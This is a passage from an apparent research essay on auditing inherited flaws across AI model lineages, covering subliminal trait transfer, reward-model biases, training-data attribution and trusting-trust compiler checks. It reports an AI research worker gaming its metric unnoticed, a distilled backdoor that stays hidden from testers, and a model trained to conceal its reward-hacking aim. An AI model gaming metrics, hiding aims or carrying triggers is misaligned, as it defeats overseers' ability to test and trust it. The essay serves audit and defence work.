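Leibniz made a similar objection using books, a closer analogy to models. In the version retold in *Are Infinite Explanations Self-Explanatory?* (Billon, 2021), scribes have been copying Euclid's *Elements of Geometry* forever, each from an older copy. Faithful copying explains why all the copies agree, but not why they are copies of the *Elements* rather than the Bible. Likewise, training each model on the previous one's output may explain why ten models all prefer owls, but not why they prefer owls to cats.

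*The Causal Principle and the PSR* (Pruss 2009) calls a chain of causes ungrounded if it has no first cause and no outside cause of the whole chain. No lineage of models goes back forever, so every lineage has a first model with the flaw, and that model got it from something other than a flawed parent. If an auditor explains that first case as well, Hume's principle seems to hold. The 90 answers explain the first case for owls, but the first case for goblins is still unexplained because OpenAI has not explained why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures.

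Sometimes the first case doesn't matter. Billon imagines monomaniacal scribes who write out the *Elements* no matter what book they are given to copy. Their behaviour explains the content of every copy, so the explanation doesn't need to mention older copies. Billon calls this *historical irrelevance*. The refusals in Claude's week-long alignment runs may be an example, if any designer would have run into them. The ideas Claude's agents started from also seem to have mattered little. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that starting from human ideas did not improve the results.

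Most lineages probably fall between the two kinds of scribe. Suppose that each model writes training text for the next, with the probabilities from the citation example, and let P be the chance that a model has the flaw. For the next model,

P(next) = 0.135 + 0.595 × P

where 0.595 is the difference between 0.73 and 0.135. One lineage starts with a flawed model and another with a sound one. The gap between their chances of having the flaw is about 60 percentage points after one generation, 35 after two, 7 after five and 0.6 after ten. Both chances approach one third.

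After ten generations, then, the first model explains almost nothing. If about a third of the models have the flaw, that is because of how often the process taints records and how often tainted records do harm. Billon has a similar case in which people repeatedly adjust a stick, each time halving the difference between its length and a certain fixed length. Billon compares such cases to Ronald Fisher's explanation of why there are about as many males as females. On Fisher's explanation, natural selection corrects any departure from that ratio, so the ratio in earlier generations is irrelevant.

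The owl preference faded differently, with each step losing less than the one before. From the first to the fifth generation, each student kept an average of 95.5% of its predecessor's internal measure, and from the fifth to the tenth, 98.5%. At a constant 95.5%, only about 1% of the first student's level would be left by the hundredth generation, compared with about 60% on the curve that Vo and colleagues fitted. Nobody has tested whether the curve holds that far, but if it does, the first teacher would still be relevant at the hundredth generation.

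These are all single chains, but real models learn from many sources, which may have learned from one another. Vo and colleagues note that mixing sources could dilute a hidden trait, or reinforce it if it arrives by several paths. They leave this for later work.

### Models that change how their successors are made

In the citation example, the probabilities stayed the same in every generation, but a model that designs training or checks data could change them. Suppose flawed models weaken the rules for screening data, so that the chance of a flawed model tainting the next record rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The share of models with the flaw would then settle at about 49% instead of 33%. An explanation of the extra 16 points has to include the weakened rules and the models that weakened them.

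Laland and colleagues call this kind of feedback *reciprocal causation*. In one of their examples, people planted crops and inadvertently created breeding grounds for mosquitoes. Malaria spread, and natural selection then favoured people with some resistance to it. People altered the environment again by making the insecticide DDT. An explanation of the resistance that took the environment as given would leave out how farming had helped malaria spread.

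Organisms can also leave altered surroundings to their descendants, and even to other species, which biologists call ecological inheritance. Datasets, filters and training code can pass on a model's influence in a similar way. A quality filter can remain in use long after developers have retired the model whose ratings it imitates, and it can affect models with no other connection to that one.

Mayr's defenders have an answer to this. Stuart West and colleagues complained that research on human cooperation had mixed up how a behaviour works with why it evolved. Thom Scott-Phillips and colleagues argued similarly that in language, cultural transmission is a proximate mechanism, and that an ultimate explanation has to say what reproductive benefit the behaviour brings. For AI, this would mean that a model's effect on its successor's training is just a detail of how the successor developed.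 To explain why the trait lasts, one should ask what makes developers and users keep it.

That is a useful reminder, because people do choose which models and settings to keep. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, for instance. But the reply works only if people's choices are independent of the models. When an older model grades the candidates for release, what developers keep depends partly on that model's preferences, which came from its own training. In a later paper, *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues agree that Mayr's distinction still has explanatory value, but they object to the inference that an organism's development is irrelevant to evolutionary questions. It would be a mistake to make the same inference about training runs.

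Reciprocal causation doesn't refute the screening-off argument. Numbering the generations turns the loop into a line, in which the first model affects the second model's record, the second affects the third's, and so on. Each record still screens off everything before it.

But researchers can't answer every question about what would have happened otherwise from a record alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word, which the student learns to match. Tang found that preferences pass to students this way too. The text depends on the student and the training signal depends on both models, so a student with different starting weights would have produced a different record. To find out what it would have contained, researchers need the teacher as well as a log of its past responses.

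### Whether data is riskier than algorithms

An auditor with limited time might want to trace data further back than design decisions. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler give some support for this in a forum post from the GPT-4 era. They tentatively regard AI-made changes to training data as riskier than AI-made changes to algorithms, which for them include architectures, optimizers, settings and loss functions.

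Their main reason is that models get most of their behaviour from data, while changes to algorithms have mostly been "value neutral". An older type of network might be worse at learning from examples in its prompt, but there is no reason to expect it to be more hostile to users. They see a parallel in people, whose values now change mainly through culture rather than brain evolution.

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel and the optimizer Lion fit this view well, but training objectives do not. In the sycophancy experiments, Claude's agents reduced flattery much more once they could use one further training objective. Pope and colleagues' definition counts a loss function as part of the algorithm, so in this case the algorithm itself changed how much the model flattered. Algorithmic choices also affect how much a model picks up from its data. For example, the rank used in low-rank training had a large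 effect on whether a student picked up its teacher's favourite animal.

They also argued that supervising data was more urgent because language models were already good at simple data curation but still far from human level at AI research. That reason is out of date, because models now propose and test whole training methods.

That work has its own risks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes automated research by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. In one run, an AI worker spent part of its time gaming the metric it was supposed to improve, and the human researcher didn't notice, despite knowing the task well. In a successor's training record, a method chosen because it gamed a metric would look like any other design decision.

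Pope and colleagues' last reason is that new algorithms and alignment techniques seem unlikely to interfere with each other much. A model that replaced attention with a different component could probably still learn from human feedback, perhaps after some annoying tuning. The claim is plausible for architecture changes, and they wanted experiments to test it.

On the data side, Pope and colleagues worry that small biases could compound. Suppose a model slightly biased against some group filters its successor's training text by removing whatever it finds factually implausible. It might remove more favourable texts about the group than hostile ones, so its successor would be more biased and would filter more harshly. The experiments by Roe and colleagues suggest that this kind of growth isn't the normal result of training on a predecessor's text. In one of their models, misalignment grew when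 each round used 30 sampled documents, but it held steady or faded with 50. However, they did not have each model choose which existing texts to remove, so they did not test the loop Pope and colleagues describe.

It is better to divide the risks by whether a change can favour one behaviour over another. A faster kernel speeds up training for every behaviour, but a reward, filter or training objective can strengthen flattery without changing bluntness, whether a developer classes it as data or as an algorithm. Changes that can favour one behaviour in this way are the ones worth tracing further back.

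### Three places to stop

An explanation could stop where variation no longer matters, where someone can intervene, or where human choices begin. These rules can give different stopping points in the same case.

| Stopping rule | Goblin metaphors | Owl preference |
|---|---|---|
| Where variation ceases to matter | Whatever made the Nerdy reward favour creatures | The first teacher's training |
| Where someone can intervene | The reward and the training examples | The numbers given to any one generation |
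| Where human choices begin | The decision to train a nerdy personality | The choice of owls for the 90 answers |

Under the first rule, an auditor goes back another step only if a different ancestor at that step would have noticeably changed the chance of the flaw. In the citation example, an auditor who ignores differences of less than five percentage points can ignore ancestors six or more generations back. This is the best rule for explaining a trait, but it requires probabilities that developers seldom have. The result also depends on which alternatives the auditor considers. Replacing Claude as the designer of alignment training might change little if the new designer were a researcher who had read the same papers, but a designer who had read none of them might do something quite different.

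An explanation that stops where someone can intervene is easier to give, and it is often enough for a repair. Where it stops depends on who is asking. Hugging Face could replace the classifier that selected SmolLM3's mathematics pages but could not retrain Llama. Someone who only uses SmolLM3 can do neither.

The easiest place to intervene isn't always the most effective. A filter for the word "goblin" is simple, for example, but would leave any reward for whimsy in place. Repairing an earlier model doesn't fix a later one that has already trained on its text. Because the earlier model affects the later one only through that text, even retraining the later model would reproduce the flaw unless the developer also replaced the text.

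An explanation of who was responsible can reasonably stop at human choices, but people make choices at every stage. When Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early Opus 4.8, for example, people had already set the goals and limits of that work. The nearest human choice is in the last training run, and there are others in the training of every earlier model. The rule therefore doesn't give a single stopping point unless someone says which choice matters.

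Published lineages usually stop where the documents run out. Adhikesaven and colleagues' definition of a direct dependency has no natural end, because it also covers whatever shaped each dependency. ModSleuth therefore lets users search every branch evenly, follow one branch as far as possible, or expand only the most connected ancestors at each step. Its chains end where it could not trace the published sources any further, and an ancestor beyond that point might matter more than an ancestor two steps back.

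An auditor investigating a single flawed model usually has little reason to look further back than the model's record if that record is complete and readable. Going back to an ancestor is worthwhile when several successors share the flaw, when part of the record is missing, or when the influence is in text that nobody can interpret. The auditor should then look for the earliest model whose replacement would have made a real difference, and explain that model's flaw by something other than a flawed parent.

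## How an audit can tell an inherited flaw from a shared cause

Finding the same flaw in two models is easier than showing that one got it from the other. Suppose an older model and its successor both invent citations. The successor may have learned this from text the older model wrote. But both models may have learned it from the same web pages, or the same team may have rewarded both for answers that looked well sourced. Each could also have developed the flaw independently, since a made-up reference is an easy way to satisfy someone who asks for one.

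### Homology and convergence

Biologists faced a version of this problem long before AI models existed. *On the hodological criterion for homology* quotes the anatomist Richard Owen's definition of a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". After Darwin, biologists explained these similarities by common descent. They now use *homology* for similarity due to shared ancestry and *convergence* for similarity that evolved separately.

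The same organ can be both homologous and convergent. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because both animals descend from a four-limbed ancestor, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor couldn't fly. An auditor has to be equally specific about a flaw, because a successor model might inherit a general eagerness to please but develop the habit of inventing citations independently.

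*On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* describes similarity as an observation and homology, or shared ancestry, as a hypothesis to explain it. Two proteins may look alike because they come from one ancestral gene or because separate genes evolved similar forms to serve the same function, and even a statistically significant similarity doesn't show which. A family tree helps distinguish the two. *Embracing the comparative approach* warns that comparing a few distant species without a reliable tree gives only very vague hypotheses about homology, and the same is presumably true of comparing two models without records of what went into them.

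Shared training data and a shared team don't fit neatly into either category. A team that rewards two models for the same behaviour is probably most like a breeder who keeps selecting for the same traits.

### What each cause predicts

An auditor can replace the ancestor and keep the rest of the recipe, retrain without the ancestor's text and scores, look for the flaw in an unrelated lineage, or replace the model that designed the training. The table gives the expected result of each test if the flaw has a single cause.

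| Cause of the flaw | Ancestor replaced | Its text and scores removed | Unrelated lineage | Designer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor's text or scores | Flaw goes | Flaw goes | Usually absent | Flaw stays |
| Ancestor's design choices | Flaw stays if the design does | Flaw stays | Usually absent | Flaw goes |
| Common human data | Flaw stays | Flaw stays | Often present | Flaw stays |
| The same team's choices | Flaw stays | Flaw stays | Usually absent | Flaw stays |
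| Separate arrival | Flaw stays | Flaw stays | Often present | Flaw stays |

An audit would give the same results whether models share a flaw because they trained on common human data or because each arrived at it separately. Telling these apart takes a further experiment that changes the human data, and even that can mislead. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studies how language models represent numbers and finds that very different kinds of network learn features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10. A network can learn the more useful form of these features from either ordinary text or addition problems, so removing only one of the two sources might change nothing.

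### Replacing the ancestor

The best published example of this test concerns reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Developers usually build a reward model from the weights of an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one built from Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest and one built from Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

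Across ten leading reward models, those built from Llama favoured words about achievement and those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models. They then trained their own reward models, varying only the base model, and the difference appeared again and was surprisingly durable. Because the preference data and settings were identical, neither the data nor the team's choices can explain the difference.

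This kind of bias can then spread through judging. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, and that the source of their training data doesn't explain this.

Replacing an ancestor often changes more than the auditor intended. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher with an unsafe bias and an unbiased one answered the same prompts with the same random seeds, and their answers went through the same filter for unsuitable examples. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's examples, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher, so the students differed in how much data they got as well as in who wrote it. The biased teacher also wrote much shorter plans, about 9 to 14 words compared with 65. To rule out the effect of style, the researchers added control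 teachers that wrote equally short plans, and the students of these teachers stayed close to the baseline in conversations of several turns. In larger models the filter kept most of the data and the bias still passed on, so the effect didn't depend on heavy filtering.

If the flaw survives the replacement, the new ancestor may have it too, so the auditor should first check that it doesn't. The flaw may also have survived by chance. In the citation example from the last section, the successor of a flawed ancestor had a 73% chance of the flaw, and the successor of a sound one had a 13.5% chance. With one training run of each kind, the two successors would both have the flaw or both lack it about a third of the time, even though the ancestor makes a large difference. Several runs of each kind would fix this, but they are usually affordable only for small models.

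### Removing the ancestor's outputs

Removing an ancestor's outputs from the successor's training data tests whether the successor needed them to acquire the flaw. The auditor should replace them with comparable text from another source, because otherwise the successor will also have less data. This test again requires at least two sets of training runs.

A student model can inherit a flaw even after the examples that look flawed are removed. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students to match a teacher's word probabilities, but excluded the teacher's favoured brand name from the training signal. The students' probability of naming the brand still rose to 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its starting value. The teacher had also shifted probability towards related words, and these were enough to pass on the preference. Madl got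 a similar result with an ordinary blocklist of offensive words.

A flaw may persist after an auditor removes the ancestor's outputs because it had two causes, each sufficient alone. The Nerdy reward and the creature-filled examples may have been such causes of OpenAI's goblins. The ancestor's text may also remain in the training data indirectly, through a public dataset or the answers of another model that learned from it. So a null result shows that the flaw can arise without the removed outputs, but not that those outputs had no effect in the original run.

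### Comparing with an unrelated lineage

This test takes by far the least work, because the models already exist and the auditor only has to query them. But models with no known connection make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models from a leaderboard of 71. When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

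*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, and the correlations are consistent with all three. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) attributes four model families' shared biases about writing systems to the web text they have in common. That is plausible, but a comparison of finished models can't confirm it.

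Architecture alone can make models alike. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a measure of internal similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. An auditor also cannot find a large model trained on completely separate data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) points out that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping sources such as Common Crawl, GitHub and Wikipedia.

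If most unrelated models also invent citations, the successor would probably have done so anyway, and inheritance isn't needed to explain the flaw, though it could still be the cause. If none of them do, the successor may have inherited the flaw, or the flaw may come from a choice that only this team made. The comparison is more useful when the shared flaw is unusual. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two, but such close agreement is a good reason to look for one.

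### Replacing the designer

To test the design route, the auditor gives another model the original designer's task, with the same rules and budget, and compares the results. PostTrainBench did this for ability, but nobody seems to have done it for a character flaw.

The test would be affordable on small models. At the rates in Anthropic's alignment experiments, one search would cost at most $960, and ten searches by each of two designers would cost less than $20,000. A null result may mean only that both designers chose the same published method. Including an agent without access to the literature would help test that.

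### Estimating what retraining would show

Retraining a large model to test every suspected cause would be impractical, so researchers use *training-data attribution* to try to estimate how much the model's behaviour would change if a given example had been missing from its training. Most of these methods describe the average model that a dataset would produce, but an auditor needs to explain one particular model.

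Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the effect of a training stage on a particular model. A stage S can be any set of updates, and its effect is

effect of S = γ(θ) − γ(θ′)

where θ is the finished model's weights and θ′ is the weights that the run would have reached if it had skipped the updates in S. γ measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain invented citation.

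The method finds the change that each update made to the weights and follows it through the rest of training. Suppose a model has only one weight, and an update on an ancestor's text raised it by 0.3. If each later update shrinks the difference by a tenth, about 0.177 (0.3 × 0.9⁵) remains after five updates. If the log-probability of the invented citation rises by 2 for each unit of weight, the ancestor's text raised it by an estimated 0.35. The full version also tracks momentum and weight decay, so it can detect the influence of the optimizer's saved state.

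Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining models with stages skipped. For a Gemma model fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments, the estimates for three stages correlated with the retraining results at 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. For a classifier of face photographs, the correlation was 0.84 for the last stage but only 0.55 for the first. The possible error grows exponentially with the number of updates that follow a stage, so the method is less reliable for early stages, such as pretraining, than for late ones.

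An auditor could define S as every update that used an ancestor's text. The method would work best if that text came in a block. It became worse at picking out the affected batches when Zhang and colleagues spread deliberately poisoned images evenly through training. Developers often mix synthetic text with other training data, which could cause the same problem. The method also needs a record of the weights, optimizer states and settings throughout training, and it remains unproven on large models.

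In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) study a much smaller unit, the individual sentences that a distilled model writes while it reasons. They calculate each sentence's probability, averaged over its tokens, under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. In the made-up examples below, differences of up to 0.1 count as negligible.

| Teacher | Student before | Student after | Classification |
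|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.85 | From the teacher |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | From the original student |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Shared, and unchanged by distillation |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Shared, and boosted by distillation |

On hard maths and science questions, an average of more than 70% of the sentences came from the teacher or had been boosted. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of an answer and more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

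The boosted sentences show that distillation can strengthen a habit the student already had. But the probabilities can't justify the label "from the teacher", because any capable model might find the same sentence likely. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with an unrelated model of similar ability in place of the teacher. If that model seems to explain as many sentences as the real teacher, the test has detected general competence rather than inheritance. Liu and colleagues mostly studied models with up to eight billion weights.

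### When an audit can catch a hidden trait

Whether an audit can detect subliminal transfer depends on what Madl calls the *carrier*, the part of the model the transfer requires. An audit that works well for one carrier can wrongly clear a model with a different one.

Madl's check before training, called coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first update and the change that gave the teacher its trait. A coverage of 1 means the two have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, the teacher's weights changed by 3 and 1 and the student's by 0.2 and −0.2, which gives a coverage of about 0.45. In 99.7% of comparisons between a case where the trait passed to the student and a case where it didn't, the first had higher coverage. These tests used small networks that recognise digits.

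An auditor can't rely on different starting weights to stop a preference from transferring between language models. A preference for a single word depends on how the model's output layer arranges its vocabulary, and separately trained models arrange related words in similar ways. When Madl used a student with different starting weights, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, but the student acquired the preference at least as strongly. The same thing happened in all eight settings tested.

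Preferences of this kind are easy to find after training. Madl compared each student's word probabilities with those of control students whose teachers had no trait, and looked for the word whose probability had risen most abnormally. This separated affected students from clean ones almost perfectly, and in one set of tests the favoured word ranked in the top five for all 32 students.

Sycophancy, by contrast, did not depend on particular words. When Madl left the words for agreeing and correcting out of the training signal, the student still acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims. The same scan detected something unusual about the student, but no particular word was responsible, and editing how the model handled the flagged words had no effect. Here the behaviour depends on the body of the network, not its vocabulary. The training prompts did contain users' claims,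 so this transfer is less surprising than a student acquiring a preference for owls from numbers.

### What ordinary use can miss

Madl also gave a teacher a harmless imitation of a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a trigger appears. The teacher refused requests marked as restricted unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. Students inherited the rule almost intact, but it never showed on neutral prompts. Madl searched for other prompts that would unlock the restricted requests but found none. In one model family, the backdoored student was harder to unlock than clean students, so a tester would have thought it unusually safe.

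A trait can depend on something more ordinary than a secret phrase, such as the system prompt. The tenth-generation owl students never mentioned owls when their usual system prompt was missing. Testers who use only the prompts they expect from customers will miss behaviour that depends on other prompts, and a successor often ends up in products that nobody had planned when it was tested.

Models can also learn to hide an aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to exploit supposed biases of reward models, such as by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. They then trained it not to admit this. Under automated questioning, the model almost never admitted it, even when the questioner already knew the secret. A user might notice the odd film recommendations but would have no reason to connect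 them with the decimal places. A single feature inside the model became active during many of these quirks, which would have given an auditor a clue, but Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether it would have been enough to uncover the aim.

### Rebuilding with an independent compiler

Software engineers have a stricter check on inheritance. A compiler turns the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Developers often use an old version of a compiler to compile the next, so compilers have lineages too. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson warned that a compiler could carry malicious code that no inspection of its source code would reveal.

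*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to detect this. The auditor has a suspect compiler A, its supposed source code, and an independent compiler T. The auditor first confirms that compiling the source with A reproduces A exactly. The auditor then compiles the source with T to produce a compiler B, and compiles the same source with B to produce C. If C is identical to A, bit for bit, A corresponds to its source.

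B won't be identical to A, because T generates machine code differently. But B should behave as the source specifies, so it should translate the source exactly as an uncompromised A would. Malicious code that exists only in A would make A differ from C. T may be slow, and may even contain malicious code of its own, as long as that code doesn't affect this result.

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), applies the check to GCC, a widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as T. At first the results didn't match. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build process copied part of the old compiler into the new one without rebuilding it, contrary to its own documentation. The copying wasn't malicious, and the mismatch alone didn't indicate the cause. The match also depended on details as small as the name of the folder used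 for the build. An earlier attempt on the version of GCC in Fedora, a Linux distribution, had failed because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how that version was built.

The equivalent for AI would be to rebuild a successor with an independent teacher and check whether it comes out the same. Even if nothing was wrong, the two models would almost never match bit for bit, because of random seeds and rounding. A more basic problem is that a compiler should add nothing of its own to the program, whereas developers use a teacher because they want its answers to shape the student. No source code specifies what an honest teacher would have produced. T also has to be independent of A, which is hard to arrange when models from different companies make the same mistakes.

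If the training code is deterministic, an auditor can repeat a run from its record and check that the weights match. This check corresponds to Wheeler's preliminary step and shows that the record is complete, not that the ancestors were sound. To test the ancestors, the auditor has to train several successors with each teacher and compare how often the flaw appears. This version of the replacement test is weaker because it relies on statistics instead of an exact match, but it can still be useful.

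The warning about "pop-up attacks" in Wheeler's dissertation applies better to a lineage of models. An attacker can put malicious code into the source of a compiler's second version and remove it from the source of the third. If the second version compiles the third, the malicious code can survive in the compiled third version, and an auditor who reads only the first and third sources won't find it. Similarly, bad data in the second model's training can affect the third model through text the second model writes, even if the data people supplied for the first and third was clean.

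### Records and access

Most of these tests depend on things that developers may not have kept. An audit would need the following.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, checkpoints and optimizer states | Repeating a run and estimating a stage's effect |
| Training text in its original order, with the model version and prompt behind each synthetic example | Removing one ancestor's text |
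| Scores, rejected examples, and the judge's version and criteria | Testing an ancestor's influence as a judge |
| Code, settings, random seeds and software versions | Separating a change of ancestor from a change of recipe |
| Methods proposed, alternatives considered and who approved them | Replacing the designer |
| Working copies of the ancestors | Generating new data and tracing sentences |
| Control models trained without the suspect ancestor | Setting a baseline for scans of the finished model |

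Current rules require only a small part of this. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a documentation form on which developers name any earlier model they modified or fine-tuned. They also describe their training stages, how they selected and labelled their data, and which models and methods generated synthetic data. These details cover part of the data route and perhaps some of the judging route. But signing the code is voluntary, and developers give the details to regulators on request, not to the public. A removal test also needs the synthetic data itself, not just a description of it.

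California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. An incident report could prompt an audit of a model's ancestry, but the law doesn't require developers to keep the records the audit would use.

Direct access may be more useful than either. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, and an assessor whose scope covers only the newest model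 could test it thoroughly without learning which older model graded its answers.

People inside a company can ask for a log that isn't listed on any form, and if it doesn't exist, they can find out while there is still time to start keeping it. To rerun the training, they would also need a budget and the use of the company's computers. Their access covers only that company, so an assessor at NVIDIA, for example, would have no right to see how Alibaba trained the Qwen model behind Nemotron 3 Super's reward model.

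### Whether testing the finished model is enough

A trait can persist through several releases without being inherited. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes four kinds of inertia that could carry today's behaviour into future models. Direct inertia works through training data. Institutional inertia comes from the cost to a company of rewriting its rules and training pipeline. Users and software developers come to rely on a model's habits and object when they change, as OpenAI found when it tried to drop GPT-4o. And once the public expects a behaviour, such as political impartiality, a company that abandons it is likely to face protests.

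Only direct inertia counts as inheritance in these tests. If a company keeps its models chatty because customers complain when they aren't, a new model will be chatty even if it was never trained on the old one's output, and replacing the ancestor will make no difference. Forethought also describes a version of direct inertia that a removal test could easily miss. People write about Claude and ChatGPT online, and later models may be trained on those descriptions and behave accordingly. To remove this influence, an auditor would have to take out what people wrote about the ancestor as well as the ancestor's own output.

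Forethought thinks that training a new model on an earlier model's answers could pass on much more than their content, because it teaches the new model to be the kind of character that would give such answers. Broad attitudes and goals passed on this way would be difficult to reverse, but Forethought concedes that developers can probably train away narrow behaviours that are easy to notice.

This concession supports ignoring the model's history entirely. Testing a finished model takes far fewer resources than retraining it, and it measures the flaw users will encounter, wherever it came from. If a model invents citations, its developer can measure how often, train it to stop and measure again. Auditing the model's ancestors would help little in fixing such a flaw, though it could spare later models the same fix.

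The cheaper approach also works only if the tests reveal the flaw. For a visible habit, a developer can reasonably test the finished model first, then compare it with unrelated models and read the documents, and retrain only if the flaw is serious or keeps coming back. But with a rule like the one in Madl's backdoor experiment, the finished model may pass every test its developer thinks to run. The developer has a better opportunity to prevent such a flaw before training, by checking the teacher or choosing another one.
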